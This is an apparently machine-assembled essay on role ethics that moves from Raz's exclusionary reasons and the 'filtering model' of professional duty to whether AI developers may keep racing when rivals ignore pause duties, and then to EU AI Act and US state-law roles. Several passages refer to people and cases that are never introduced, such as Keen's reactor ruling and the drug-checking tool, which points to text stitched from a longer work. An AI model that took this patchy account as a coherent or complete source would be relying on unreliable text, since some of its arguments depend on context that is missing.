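The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described how a duty can block some reasons but not all. In his example, an army officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that his friend may be right, but says that as a subordinate he isn't the one to decide what is best.

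If Jeremy treated the order only as a strong reason, he would have to weigh it against his friend's arguments. Raz thinks the order also gives him an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It excludes only some of them. An order to take the van may exclude the tradesman's inconvenience as a reason to disobey, but Jeremy should refuse an order to torture the tradesman, because his duty to obey does not exclude the reasons against torture.

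Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that a reason excluded by a duty is still a reason, but not one you should act on. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and a neighbour then invites you to a delicious brunch. The brunch is still a good reason to skip lunch, and you may think about it, but you should not break your promise because of it. If an elderly relative urgently needs help, however, you may break the promise, because it never excluded reasons of that kind.

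Heuer concludes that you ought to do what all your reasons together favour, and also that you ought not to act on the excluded ones. When these conflict, some regret is appropriate even if you choose correctly. For example, a parent who has promised to choose a school purely for the child's benefit may have to pick an expensive one far away, and the fees and long journeys are still drawbacks.

She adds that exclusion applies only when someone breaks the duty. If you keep a promise to have lunch with someone because you expect to enjoy yourself, you have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a developer violates an exclusion if it hides a fault to protect its profits, but not if it discloses one to avoid a lawsuit.

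Some philosophers think ordinary weighing can account for all this. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons are never needed in deliberation. The torture example cannot settle the dispute, because someone who thinks weighing is enough can say that the reasons against torture are too strong to be outweighed. A more useful test is to make the excluded reason stronger. If Keen's duty only outweighed the shortage, a large enough shortage would have required her to approve the restart. If her duty excluded the shortage, its size made no difference to her ruling, though a larger shortage would have given Parliament more reason to step in.

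### Filtering

Russell extends Raz's idea to roles in general and calls the result the filtering model. A role-holder first works out which considerations her role excludes. She then weighs the rest, including the reasons her role gives her and any ordinary moral reasons it does not exclude. Only a legitimate role can exclude considerations. The weight of the reasons a role adds depends on how well justified it is, so a legitimate role that does little good can exclude considerations but adds only weak reasons.

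On this model, Keen had to disregard the shortage when she ruled on the reactor. The remaining considerations, chiefly the licence and the risk of an accident, favoured keeping the reactor shut. Parliament's role did not require it to disregard the shortage, so it could properly reach the opposite decision from the same facts. Russell credits Keen with professional integrity, by which he means keeping to the duties of a role under pressure to do something that might have been right for someone without that role.

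This verdict depends on whether Keen was right about what her role excluded. Bradley Trost, a government member of the committee, pointed out that the commission's statute required it to prevent unreasonable risk to people's health and safety and did not exclude cancer patients. The statute also let the commission make any order it considered necessary to protect health in an emergency. According to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*, the government similarly complained that Keen had overlooked the commission's power to act on its own initiative. Keen replied that the cabinet would not have needed its directive if the commission already had to consider isotopes.

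The wording of the general mandate favours her, because it covers risks "associated with" producing and using nuclear substances, and a missed scan is a risk of not having them. The emergency power has no such restriction, so Trost's case is stronger under that power.

The directive also complicates Russell's account. The statute made such directives binding on the commission, so once this one took effect, Keen's role no longer excluded the patients from consideration. She had only a few hours to respond before the government introduced its bill, so Lunn's later complaint that the commission had not changed course was rather unfair. But the cabinet's legitimate way to change what the regulator considered was to publish an order rather than make a weekend telephone call.

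Russell says he might judge the case differently if lawmakers had been unable to act quickly. This large concession suggests that Keen could leave the patients out of her decision partly because someone else was able to consider them.

### Requirements and permissions

Robert Garrow, on trial for murder in New York State in the 1970s, told his lawyers that he had killed two other teenagers and told them where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, found the bodies and kept the secret for months, even when the victims' parents asked Armani for information. Luban defended them by arguing that confidentiality is so important to criminal justice that it outweighed the reasons to tell the parents. His critics answered that an anonymous tip would hardly have damaged the legal system and would have ended the parents' uncertainty.

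On the filtering model, the parents' grief was a powerful reason to speak, but the lawyers' role excluded it. That would explain why Armani thought he had acted rightly and still felt terrible. Russell finds the case harder than Keen's because the professional code of the time left it unclear whether such an extreme situation was an exception. The American Bar Association's current rules make an exception for preventing "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm." That exception would not have applied to Garrow's victims, who were already dead, but it shows that a profession can limit even a very strict exclusion when people are still in danger.

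Keen and the lawyers had to set certain reasons aside, but other roles only permit this. Russell's example is Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, who charms television audiences and persuades a state congress not to put poison labels on cigarette packets. A balancer would say Naylor should resign or do his job badly, while a shielding theorist would say he does it well. Russell regards the role as legitimate because a democracy with a market economy lets legal businesses hire advocates. He thinks the role permits Naylor to disregard smokers' health and some demands to be candid when choosing his tactics.

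But Naylor could take these things into account without failing as a lobbyist, so people can fairly criticise him for ignoring them. Russell compares him to someone who is obnoxious even though he is within his rights to speak freely.

### Can a role permit what would otherwise be wrong?

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) argues that even this gives roles too much power, because roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would be wrong without them.

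Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where everyone is ruthlessly selfish. Avarice tricks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's home, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. In neighbouring Roland, people have the same selfish aims, but each appoints a trustee to pursue those aims and acts as a trustee for someone else. The same kinds of trickery and harm occur, but everyone now acts on a client's behalf and feels virtuous for doing so. He asks how working for a client could make these acts right. A promise to the client can't make them right, because a contract killer's promise to kill has no moral force.

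The usual defence is that everyone benefits from a system in which people pursue narrow aims, as competing firms and opposing lawyers do. Applbaum replies that the benefits must be shown in each case, and that even real benefits would not permit each participant to pursue those aims. A society may gain from having many conflicting opinions, but that gives nobody a good reason to adopt or spread a false one.

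Luban makes a related complaint that exclusionary reasons would let people in roles stop thinking about morality. Russell replies to Luban and Applbaum that working out what a role excludes takes moral judgement, and that people who enter a role commit themselves, as persons, to acting as it requires. This is a good answer to Luban, since Keen and Armani both had to think hard about the limits of their duties, but a weaker one to Applbaum, because a lobbyist's commitment to his employer cannot release him from what he owes to smokers.

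The permission would therefore have to come from the institution's legitimacy, but Russell says little about how legitimacy could provide it. He sets a fairly low bar for legitimacy, although the basis of legitimacy is disputed. He writes that people usually defend exclusions by appealing to hierarchies, competition or the relationship between agents and those they represent, but he gives no general test. He is even reluctant to say that the requirements to be honest and avoid harm always apply.

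*In defense of exclusionary reasons* supplies part of what is missing. It points out that people often want a decision to have a certain character, which is possible only if the decision-maker considers a limited set of reasons. For example, a prize would no longer be for the best essay if the judges considered which entrant most needed the money. Keen's exclusion has this kind of justification, because the public could not learn from a safety ruling whether the reactor met the safety standard if the ruling varied with the demand for isotopes. It is much harder to justify in this way letting Naylor disregard smokers' health.

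### An evaluator under pressure to pass a system

Suppose short-staffed hospitals learn that the evaluator of the drug-checking tool is about to fail it. They urge the evaluator to pass it anyway, arguing that exhausted doctors miss more dangerous drug combinations than the tool would. They may be right. The table shows which considerations could affect the evaluator's decision under each model.

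| Consideration | Balancing | Shielding | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool invents a prescription check in one simulated case in fifty | Counts | Counts if the evaluator's rules cover it | Counts |
| Hospitals are short of staff and want the tool | Counts | Does not count unless the rules mention it | Does not count towards the test result |
| A doctor is about to rely on an invented check | Counts | Counts if the rules cover it | Counts as a reason to warn her |

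A balancer might tell the evaluator to pass the tool, since one generous result would probably do little damage to testing as a whole. Luban defended Garrow's lawyers, and his critics made the same kind of point about an anonymous tip. Shielding has the opposite weakness, because an evaluator whose contract covers only other hazards could ignore the fault completely.

On the filtering model, the evaluator should leave the hospitals' needs out of the result, because a pass is supposed to mean that the tool met the standard. Rules on evaluators' independence help them do this. The evaluator can still publish any evidence that overworked doctors make more mistakes than the tool, and let each hospital decide whether to use the tool. Keen's refusal could keep a reactor shut, but an evaluator's bad report keeps a tool out of use only if a law or contract requires a pass.

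The hospitals' argument is stronger if a pass is compulsory and nobody can grant an exemption. For the same reason, Russell might have judged Keen differently if Parliament had been unable to act. But the evaluator should still ask for an openly declared exemption, because a false pass would hide the fault from the doctors who have to watch for it.

### A manager who cites shareholder value

A manager at the developer wants to release the tool without mentioning the fault. She says that her job is to maximise shareholder value and that patients' safety is the hospital's concern. On the balancing model this is a poor defence, because the shareholders' gain is only one consideration and possible injuries to patients matter much more. A shielding theorist could accept the defence if profit were the only rule of a legitimate role. But Friedman, whose view Russell places close to the shielding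 model, also expected managers to respect law and ethical custom.

Russell's main example of filtering in business is the work of the philosopher Joseph Heath. Heath thinks managers may set aside many ordinary moral concerns because competition makes markets efficient, but they may not profit in ways that undermine that efficiency. They may cut prices even if a family firm suffers badly, but they may not agree with rivals to keep prices high. By this reasoning, the manager may release a better product that ruins a competitor, but she may not hide a dangerous fault. Competition cannot reward safer tools if buyers don't know which ones are safe, and the sale price would not reflect the harm to patients. Heath allows some departures from ordinary honesty, so his view does not support a duty to tell customers everything.

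The manager's claim also blurs the difference between what her job requires and what it permits. Heath thinks that managers' accountability to shareholders turns some of their permissions into obligations, but shareholders usually give managers much discretion over how to serve them. If that discretion allowed her to delay the release, then not delaying it was her choice, and the hospital can call her callous just as Naylor's critics can call him a profiteer.

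A direct order from the chief executive would remove some of her discretion, but like the order to take the van, it would have limits. It could settle which of several reasonably safe release dates to choose, though it could not exclude from her decision the danger to patients who do not know about the fault and have had no say in whether to accept the risk.

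## Does a developer's duty lapse when competitors ignore it?

The manager who wants to release the drug-checking tool can also argue that if her company delays, the hospital will buy a similar tool from a rival that tests less, and patients will be worse off. Her company can answer this by telling the hospital about the fault and letting it compare suppliers. Developers of the most advanced models make the same argument about much larger dangers, such as models that help people build weapons or that escape their developers' control. Most of the people at risk from those models are not customers, so they cannot choose a supplier.

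The argument starts from the premise that the chance of a disaster depends on every developer that could cause one. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and take the lead, so the total danger will be greater than if the careful developer had continued. On this view, a duty to pause exists only because pausing makes people safer, so a developer has no such duty when pausing alone would put them in more danger.

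### Conscience and profit

None of these steps refers to profit, and a charity that built AI at a loss could make the same argument. The argument differs from self-interest in what a company would do if it became certain that its rivals were about to stop. A company that cared only about the danger would stop too, while one that cared only about sales would carry on and take the whole market.

The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. That describes companies that mainly want to win, but companies that mainly want to avoid a disaster face an assurance problem, in which each would rather stop as long as the others do and needs a reliable way to check that they have. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report on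 leaders who mainly want to avoid a disaster, written by a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group concludes that such leaders could sustain a pause for at least ten years if manufacturers stopped making chips suited to training advanced models and instead made chips that can only run approved models.

As long as rivals keep going, though, a developer can have moral and commercial reasons for the same choice, and outsiders cannot tell which it is acting on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Dario Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Amodei may well be sincere, but the argument depends heavily on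 estimates, and other people have good reason not to take his company's estimates on trust.

### Two firms

Suppose firms A and B have each nearly finished a powerful new model. If A releases its model with partial safeguards, A takes the market, B holds back, and the risk of disaster is 2%. If A pauses and B releases without safeguards, the risk is 5%. If both pause, the risk is zero.

Let q be the probability that B follows A's pause. Pausing then leaves a risk of (1 − q) × 5%, which is below 2% only if q is above 0.6.

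| Chance that B follows | Risk if A pauses | Risk if A releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 2% |

If A thinks the chance, q, is 0.5, it can say in good faith that pausing would make the world more dangerous. But this conclusion also depends on A's estimates of the risk from its own release (a) and the risk from B's (b), and nobody can measure such risks to within a percentage point. Pausing lowers the risk only if q is above 1 − a/b. Suppose the true risks are 3% and 4%, so that A was wrong by one percentage point each time. The threshold then falls from 0.6 to 0.25, and a q of 0.5 is high enough for pausing to lower the risk.

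A's interests bias all three estimates in the same direction. A benefits from believing that its own safeguards are good, that its rival is reckless, and that the rival's leaders would not follow A's example. This bias doesn't require anyone at A to lie, since people who joined because they thought A was the careful company will tend to keep thinking so.

B's staff may think the same about B. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that any competitor can claim to be the good side that must stay ahead of the bad one. Suppose A and B each put their own risk at 2% and the other's at 5%. At most one of them can be right about being the more careful firm, but if each doubts that the other would join a pause, both will race even though both would have preferred a joint pause.

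The example also assumes, in A's favour, that A's release keeps B's model off the market. If B would release without safeguards anyway, A's release adds a second danger. If the risks are independent, the total is about 6.9% when both release and 5% when only B does, so A should pause even if B is certain not to. A developer that relies on the argument therefore has to explain how releasing its own model keeps careless developers' models off the market.

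Amodei calls his explanation the "Race to the Top". A careful and successful company publishes safety methods that others can copy, and rivals match its practices to compete for recruits and customers. He explicitly does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if the best safety practices are still far from adequate.

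William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, suggests some protection against convenient estimates in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision, and he wants racers to write down in advance when they would stop and to check that the race is really close. He also asks for a wide margin for error, saying that benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides would not justify imposing a serious risk on others, though ten times might. At q = 0.5, A's release imposes a 2% risk to avoid one of 2.5%, a ratio of only 1.25. Someone who cares only about total risk will see no reason for the margin, because excessive caution could also lead to deaths. Saunders answers that when a failure is irreversible, people should fear mistaken action more than mistaken inaction.

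### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, argued that people who judge acts wholly or mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to challenge the excuse that someone else will do the act anyway. He distinguished this from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To challenge that second excuse, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the following week each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl instead. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry.

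Small harms add up, as when many bandits each steal a few beans from a village, so a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that it contributes only a little to a danger many companies create. But this argument does not answer the excuse that a competitor would do the same work if the developer stopped. If one bandit stays home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans.

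Refusing can still affect what other people do. Glover, quoted by Stafforini, writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If A refuses to release, B's engineers may find it easier to object to their own company's plans, and A should allow for that when it estimates q.

Bernard Williams thought that consequences are not all that matters. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, a chemist with poor health and small children who badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that the job will otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results, would tell George to accept. Williams doubted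 that this was the right answer, because it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and treats the convictions around which he has built his life as just one more consideration to weigh.

A company cannot easily use this defence because, unlike an engineer deciding whether to work there, it has no life built around convictions. George's case is more useful for judging the argument for joining in. By taking the post instead of a zealot, he would have slowed the weapons research, so his argument was about as strong as it could be. A leading developer that speeds up its field has a weaker argument than George had.

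### Fair shares and endangering others

People sometimes mix the argument about danger with a complaint that it is unfair for the one company that behaves well to lose customers to those that don't. Liam Murphy gives a principled version of that complaint in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He treats the duty to promote other people's good as a joint project in which each person must do their fair share, but need not sacrifice more because others fail to do theirs.

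Suppose a six-month pause would cost each firm $100 million if they all paused together, but would cost firm A $900 million if it paused alone. Under Murphy's principle, A does not have to bear the extra $800 million that results from its rivals' refusal to pause. But A must still do whatever would do the most good at a cost of up to $100 million, which might be a shorter pause or more safety research.

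Murphy meant this principle for duties to help, and it is doubtful that refraining from endangering people is a form of help. A driver may not drive home drunk just because everyone else leaving the party is drunk too, even if staying sober means giving up more than his fair share of the evening's pleasure. Moreau's officer must look after the soldiers under her command whether or not other officers abandon theirs. If releasing a dangerous model is like driving drunk, a developer's duty not to release one does not lapse when a rival does.

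Some cases do not fit this strict view so well. Suppose a tired pilot knows that if she refuses a flight, the airline will send a colleague who has been drinking. If she can't stop the flight, it seems wrong to tell her that she must refuse in order to protect her own record. Because of her colleague's drinking, the passengers are now safer if she flies than if she refuses, and they would presumably agree to her flying if they knew the situation.

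A developer that could prove the 2% and 5% figures would be in a similar position. But the pilot can see that her colleague is drunk, while the developer is guessing about its rival, and nobody has asked the public which risk it prefers. The pilot would also have to report the airline. So a competitor's conduct can, in principle, remove a duty to pause, but only if the developer has evidence that disinterested people can check, and that evidence would have to be much better than any developer has yet published.

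### Duties that do not wait for competitors

The argument applies only where a duty's purpose depends on what other developers do. Pausing is the clearest case. The table compares it with other things people might expect of a developer.

| Duty | What changes if competitors neglect it |
|---|---|
| Pause training or release | Pausing alone may not lower the total danger |
| Protect model files from thieves | Little, unless equally capable models are already free to download |
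| Test a product before selling it | Nothing; the product can still injure the people who use it |
| Report test results honestly | Nothing; readers still need the truth about this model |
| Give evaluators an accurate picture | Nothing; a misled evaluator misleads everyone who relies on it |

A developer might try to extend the argument to honesty. If A admits to a fault that B conceals in its own tool, the hospital may choose B's more dangerous product. But A can tell the hospital to put the same questions to B, and if A lied, the hospital would lose its only means of comparing the two. Using competitors as an excuse for secrecy is also inconsistent, because A justifies carrying on by claiming to be the safer firm, and nobody can check that claim unless A reports its results truthfully.

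Amodei's first essay on slowing down AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps in September. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting the evaluators. Their reports on Anthropic are useful even if OpenAI admits no evaluators, whereas a speed limit may achieve little if only one company observes it. Karpf doubts that the evaluators will achieve much either, because the bank supervisors Amodei models them on can rely on serious government penalties.

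### Calls to slow down together

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then all at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. The companies may end up in the same competitive positions as before, with more dangerous products. The paper also considers a company that thinks releasing its own system is worse than releasing nothing, but does so because it believes a rival's system would be worse still.

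Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not race to the bottom in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies pay for more of the harm they do. The paper lists five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if no one cooperates. Outside evaluators could provide some of the trust, and chips that cannot train new models would reduce the gains from cheating.

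Axios reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Fudan University, in China, noted Anthropic's caveat that a laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less.

Staff at several companies followed on 28 July with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask any company to stop at once. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI backed the effort, saying in a statement reproduced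 in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance.

Amodei went further in November, when he outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself. The charge has some basis, because a joint slowdown would tend to preserve companies' relative positions, and Anthropic was near the front. Amodei had written in September that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

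Other parts of the November plan are harder to explain as regulatory capture. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a lenient law would ask for the opposite. A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still make the public safer, as drunk-driving laws do while benefiting taxi firms. Sacks's charge is a reason for someone other than the developers to write the rule.

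### Must a developer seek common rules?

Suppose a man is trapped under a car that two people could lift but one could not. A passer-by has no duty to try to lift it alone, but she does have a duty to shout for help. If she walks past in silence, she can't excuse herself by saying that she would have lifted if someone else had. The man's danger gives her a reason to lift with another person, and it also gives her a reason to find that person.

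The same reasoning applies to a developer that says it would pause if others did. It may have a duty to pause only if others do, but it still has a duty to try to bring that about, and how much effort this requires depends on the chance of success. Saunders includes this duty among his principles because negotiation takes few resources compared with racing and cannot succeed if nobody tries it. At a minimum, the developer should say publicly what it would agree to and accept inspection by others. It should not lobby against rules that would create the conditions it says it is waiting for.

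In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against demanding that a developer stop first to show that it is sincere. He used "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to name the view that companies worried about AI must stop regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but will probably not happen, and that much of the hope then lies with careful companies that are still in the lead. Mowshowitz grants this point but disagrees with most of the essay, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone.

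Both sides can accept a pause that is only a trial. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move those staff to safety and product work, and resume if the others do not follow. In the two-firm example, suppose A loses only some of its lead if the trial fails, leaving a risk of 2.5% instead of 5%. The trial then lowers the expected risk if q is above 0.2, rather than 0.6. Irving also thinks a trial would be easier to start than a bargain, because a company can define its own pause by its existing teams, while a promise to stop if others do would require it to act on ambiguous evidence about them.

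Nobody knows how likely rivals are to follow a pause. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes a three-month pause and notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". It also cites the effect of Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, after which the head of Germany's information security office called for a national AI safety institute. A commenter replies that Mythos posed a specific danger that outsiders could understand, and that a pause over vaguer fears would not send the same signal. A trial pause could also set Anthropic back more than Irving hopes. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's eventual lead to be less than a month, which a three-month pause would use up. But a lead that short would also leave little time for the safety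 work that is supposed to justify staying ahead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applies the same order of steps to countries. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate hard with China, and resume only if China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei rejects a pause but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He doesn't make that promise depend on what competitors do, so even he seems to think that their conduct stops being an excuse at some point.

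Antitrust law also makes it hard for companies to agree among themselves. It forbids many agreements between competitors because they usually harm customers, and a pact to release better products more slowly looks much like a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A developer can meet its duty to seek common rules without an exemption, by asking legislators to write rules that bind it and its competitors.

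## How does the law assign duties to developers and deployers?

Legislators who write rules for AI companies decide whom the rules bind by creating a legal role. The law defines who can hold the role, what puts someone into it, what duties come with it, and how it passes to someone else. In Britain, for example, a person who acquires a car to use on the road becomes its keeper, has to tax and insure it, and should notify the licensing agency when they sell it. A company can enter a legal role without agreeing to it or even noticing, and it can't change the role's duties the way it can change its own safety policy.

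### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main roles in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Importers and distributors each have a role, but most of the duties fall on providers and deployers.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 3, which defines providers and deployers. Providers include companies that sell or give away an AI system or model in the EU under their own name, or put a system into service there for their own use. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company usually becomes a provider by placing a system or model on the market, so a developer that is still training and testing a model in its laboratory is generally not a provider yet.

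The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as employment, education and migration. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider of such a system must meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system and keep documentation. Before selling the system, the provider must check it against those requirements in a conformity assessment, and it must correct faults that appear later.

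AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties when they use an AI system. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

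None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, duties for the sensitive uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready. The existing duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

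Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for older systems. Broadly, a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes its design, although systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance.

### A hiring tool

Suppose a software firm adapts another company's general-purpose language model into a tool that ranks job applicants, then sells the tool under its own name to a private employer. The Act gives each of the three companies a different role.

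| Company | Role | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell firms that build on it what they need to know, summarise its training data publicly | August 2025 for new models |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Test and document the tool, complete the conformity assessment, register the tool, correct faults | 2 December 2027 |
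| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the tool, inform the people it affects | 2 December 2027 |

The software firm is the tool's provider even though it did not train the model. It needs a written agreement with the model company covering the information and technical access it requires to comply. The Act lets providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside evaluator has to examine the tool before it goes on sale.

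Adapting the model does not normally make the software firm the model's provider as well. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the firm becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵, and an adaptation that used 10²¹ would be at one ten-thousandth of it.

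The employer must tell applicants that it is using the tool to help make decisions about them. Rejected applicants may have a right to an explanation of the part the tool played, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22*. A public hospital hiring nurses would also have to assess the tool's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. A private company that provides no public services does not have to do this when hiring staff.

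The employer remains a deployer if it later adjusts only settings that the software firm allowed for in its assessment. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Retraining the tool to imitate the employer's own past hiring decisions would probably qualify, because it could introduce biases that the software firm never tested for. The employer would then need its own conformity assessment, documentation and quality management system. It would also become the provider if it put its own brand on the tool, though in that case a contract can leave the duties with the software firm.

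Once the employer substantially modifies its copy of the tool, the software firm is no longer the provider of that copy. The firm must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the employer enough access to test the tool. It also remains the provider of the unmodified version it sells to everyone else.

An employer might even become a provider without changing any code. Suppose it buys a general chatbot that nobody has classified as high-risk and uses it to rank applicants. Article 25 covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk, and the intended purpose is whatever the original provider has stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, it has no duty to help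 the employer, which would then have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them. A cautious employer would buy a tool built for ranking applicants, which may be what the legislators wanted.

### How the Code of Practice divides responsibility inside a company

The model company has further duties if its model is among the most capable. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning the possibility of large-scale harm across the EU. The company must then assess and reduce the risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. It can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary.

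Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety undertake to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four functions:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership.** Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, manage it.
- **Support and monitoring.** An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them.
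- **Assurance.** Internal auditors, or outside ones where appropriate, tell the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate.

The head of research therefore cannot treat safety as another department's problem, and someone with less to gain from a launch checks her work. Signatories also commit to giving these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to not rewarding excessive risk-taking. These commitments address one of the failures that *What's my role?* lists, a responsibility that nobody has assigned, but they can't guarantee that a chief executive will listen to the risk officer.

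A provider that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission's AI Office can now evaluate general-purpose models, order remedies and fine their providers.

### American laws based on computing power and revenue

The main role in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the frontier developer, a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer.

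Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

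A large developer can incur this penalty by breaking its own framework, so the law gives legal force to a document that the company writes itself. The company can amend the framework, even to remove a requirement it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. But it must follow each requirement until it removes it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and also requires safety frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the payments news site The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the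 first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the proposed FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a federal regulator, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

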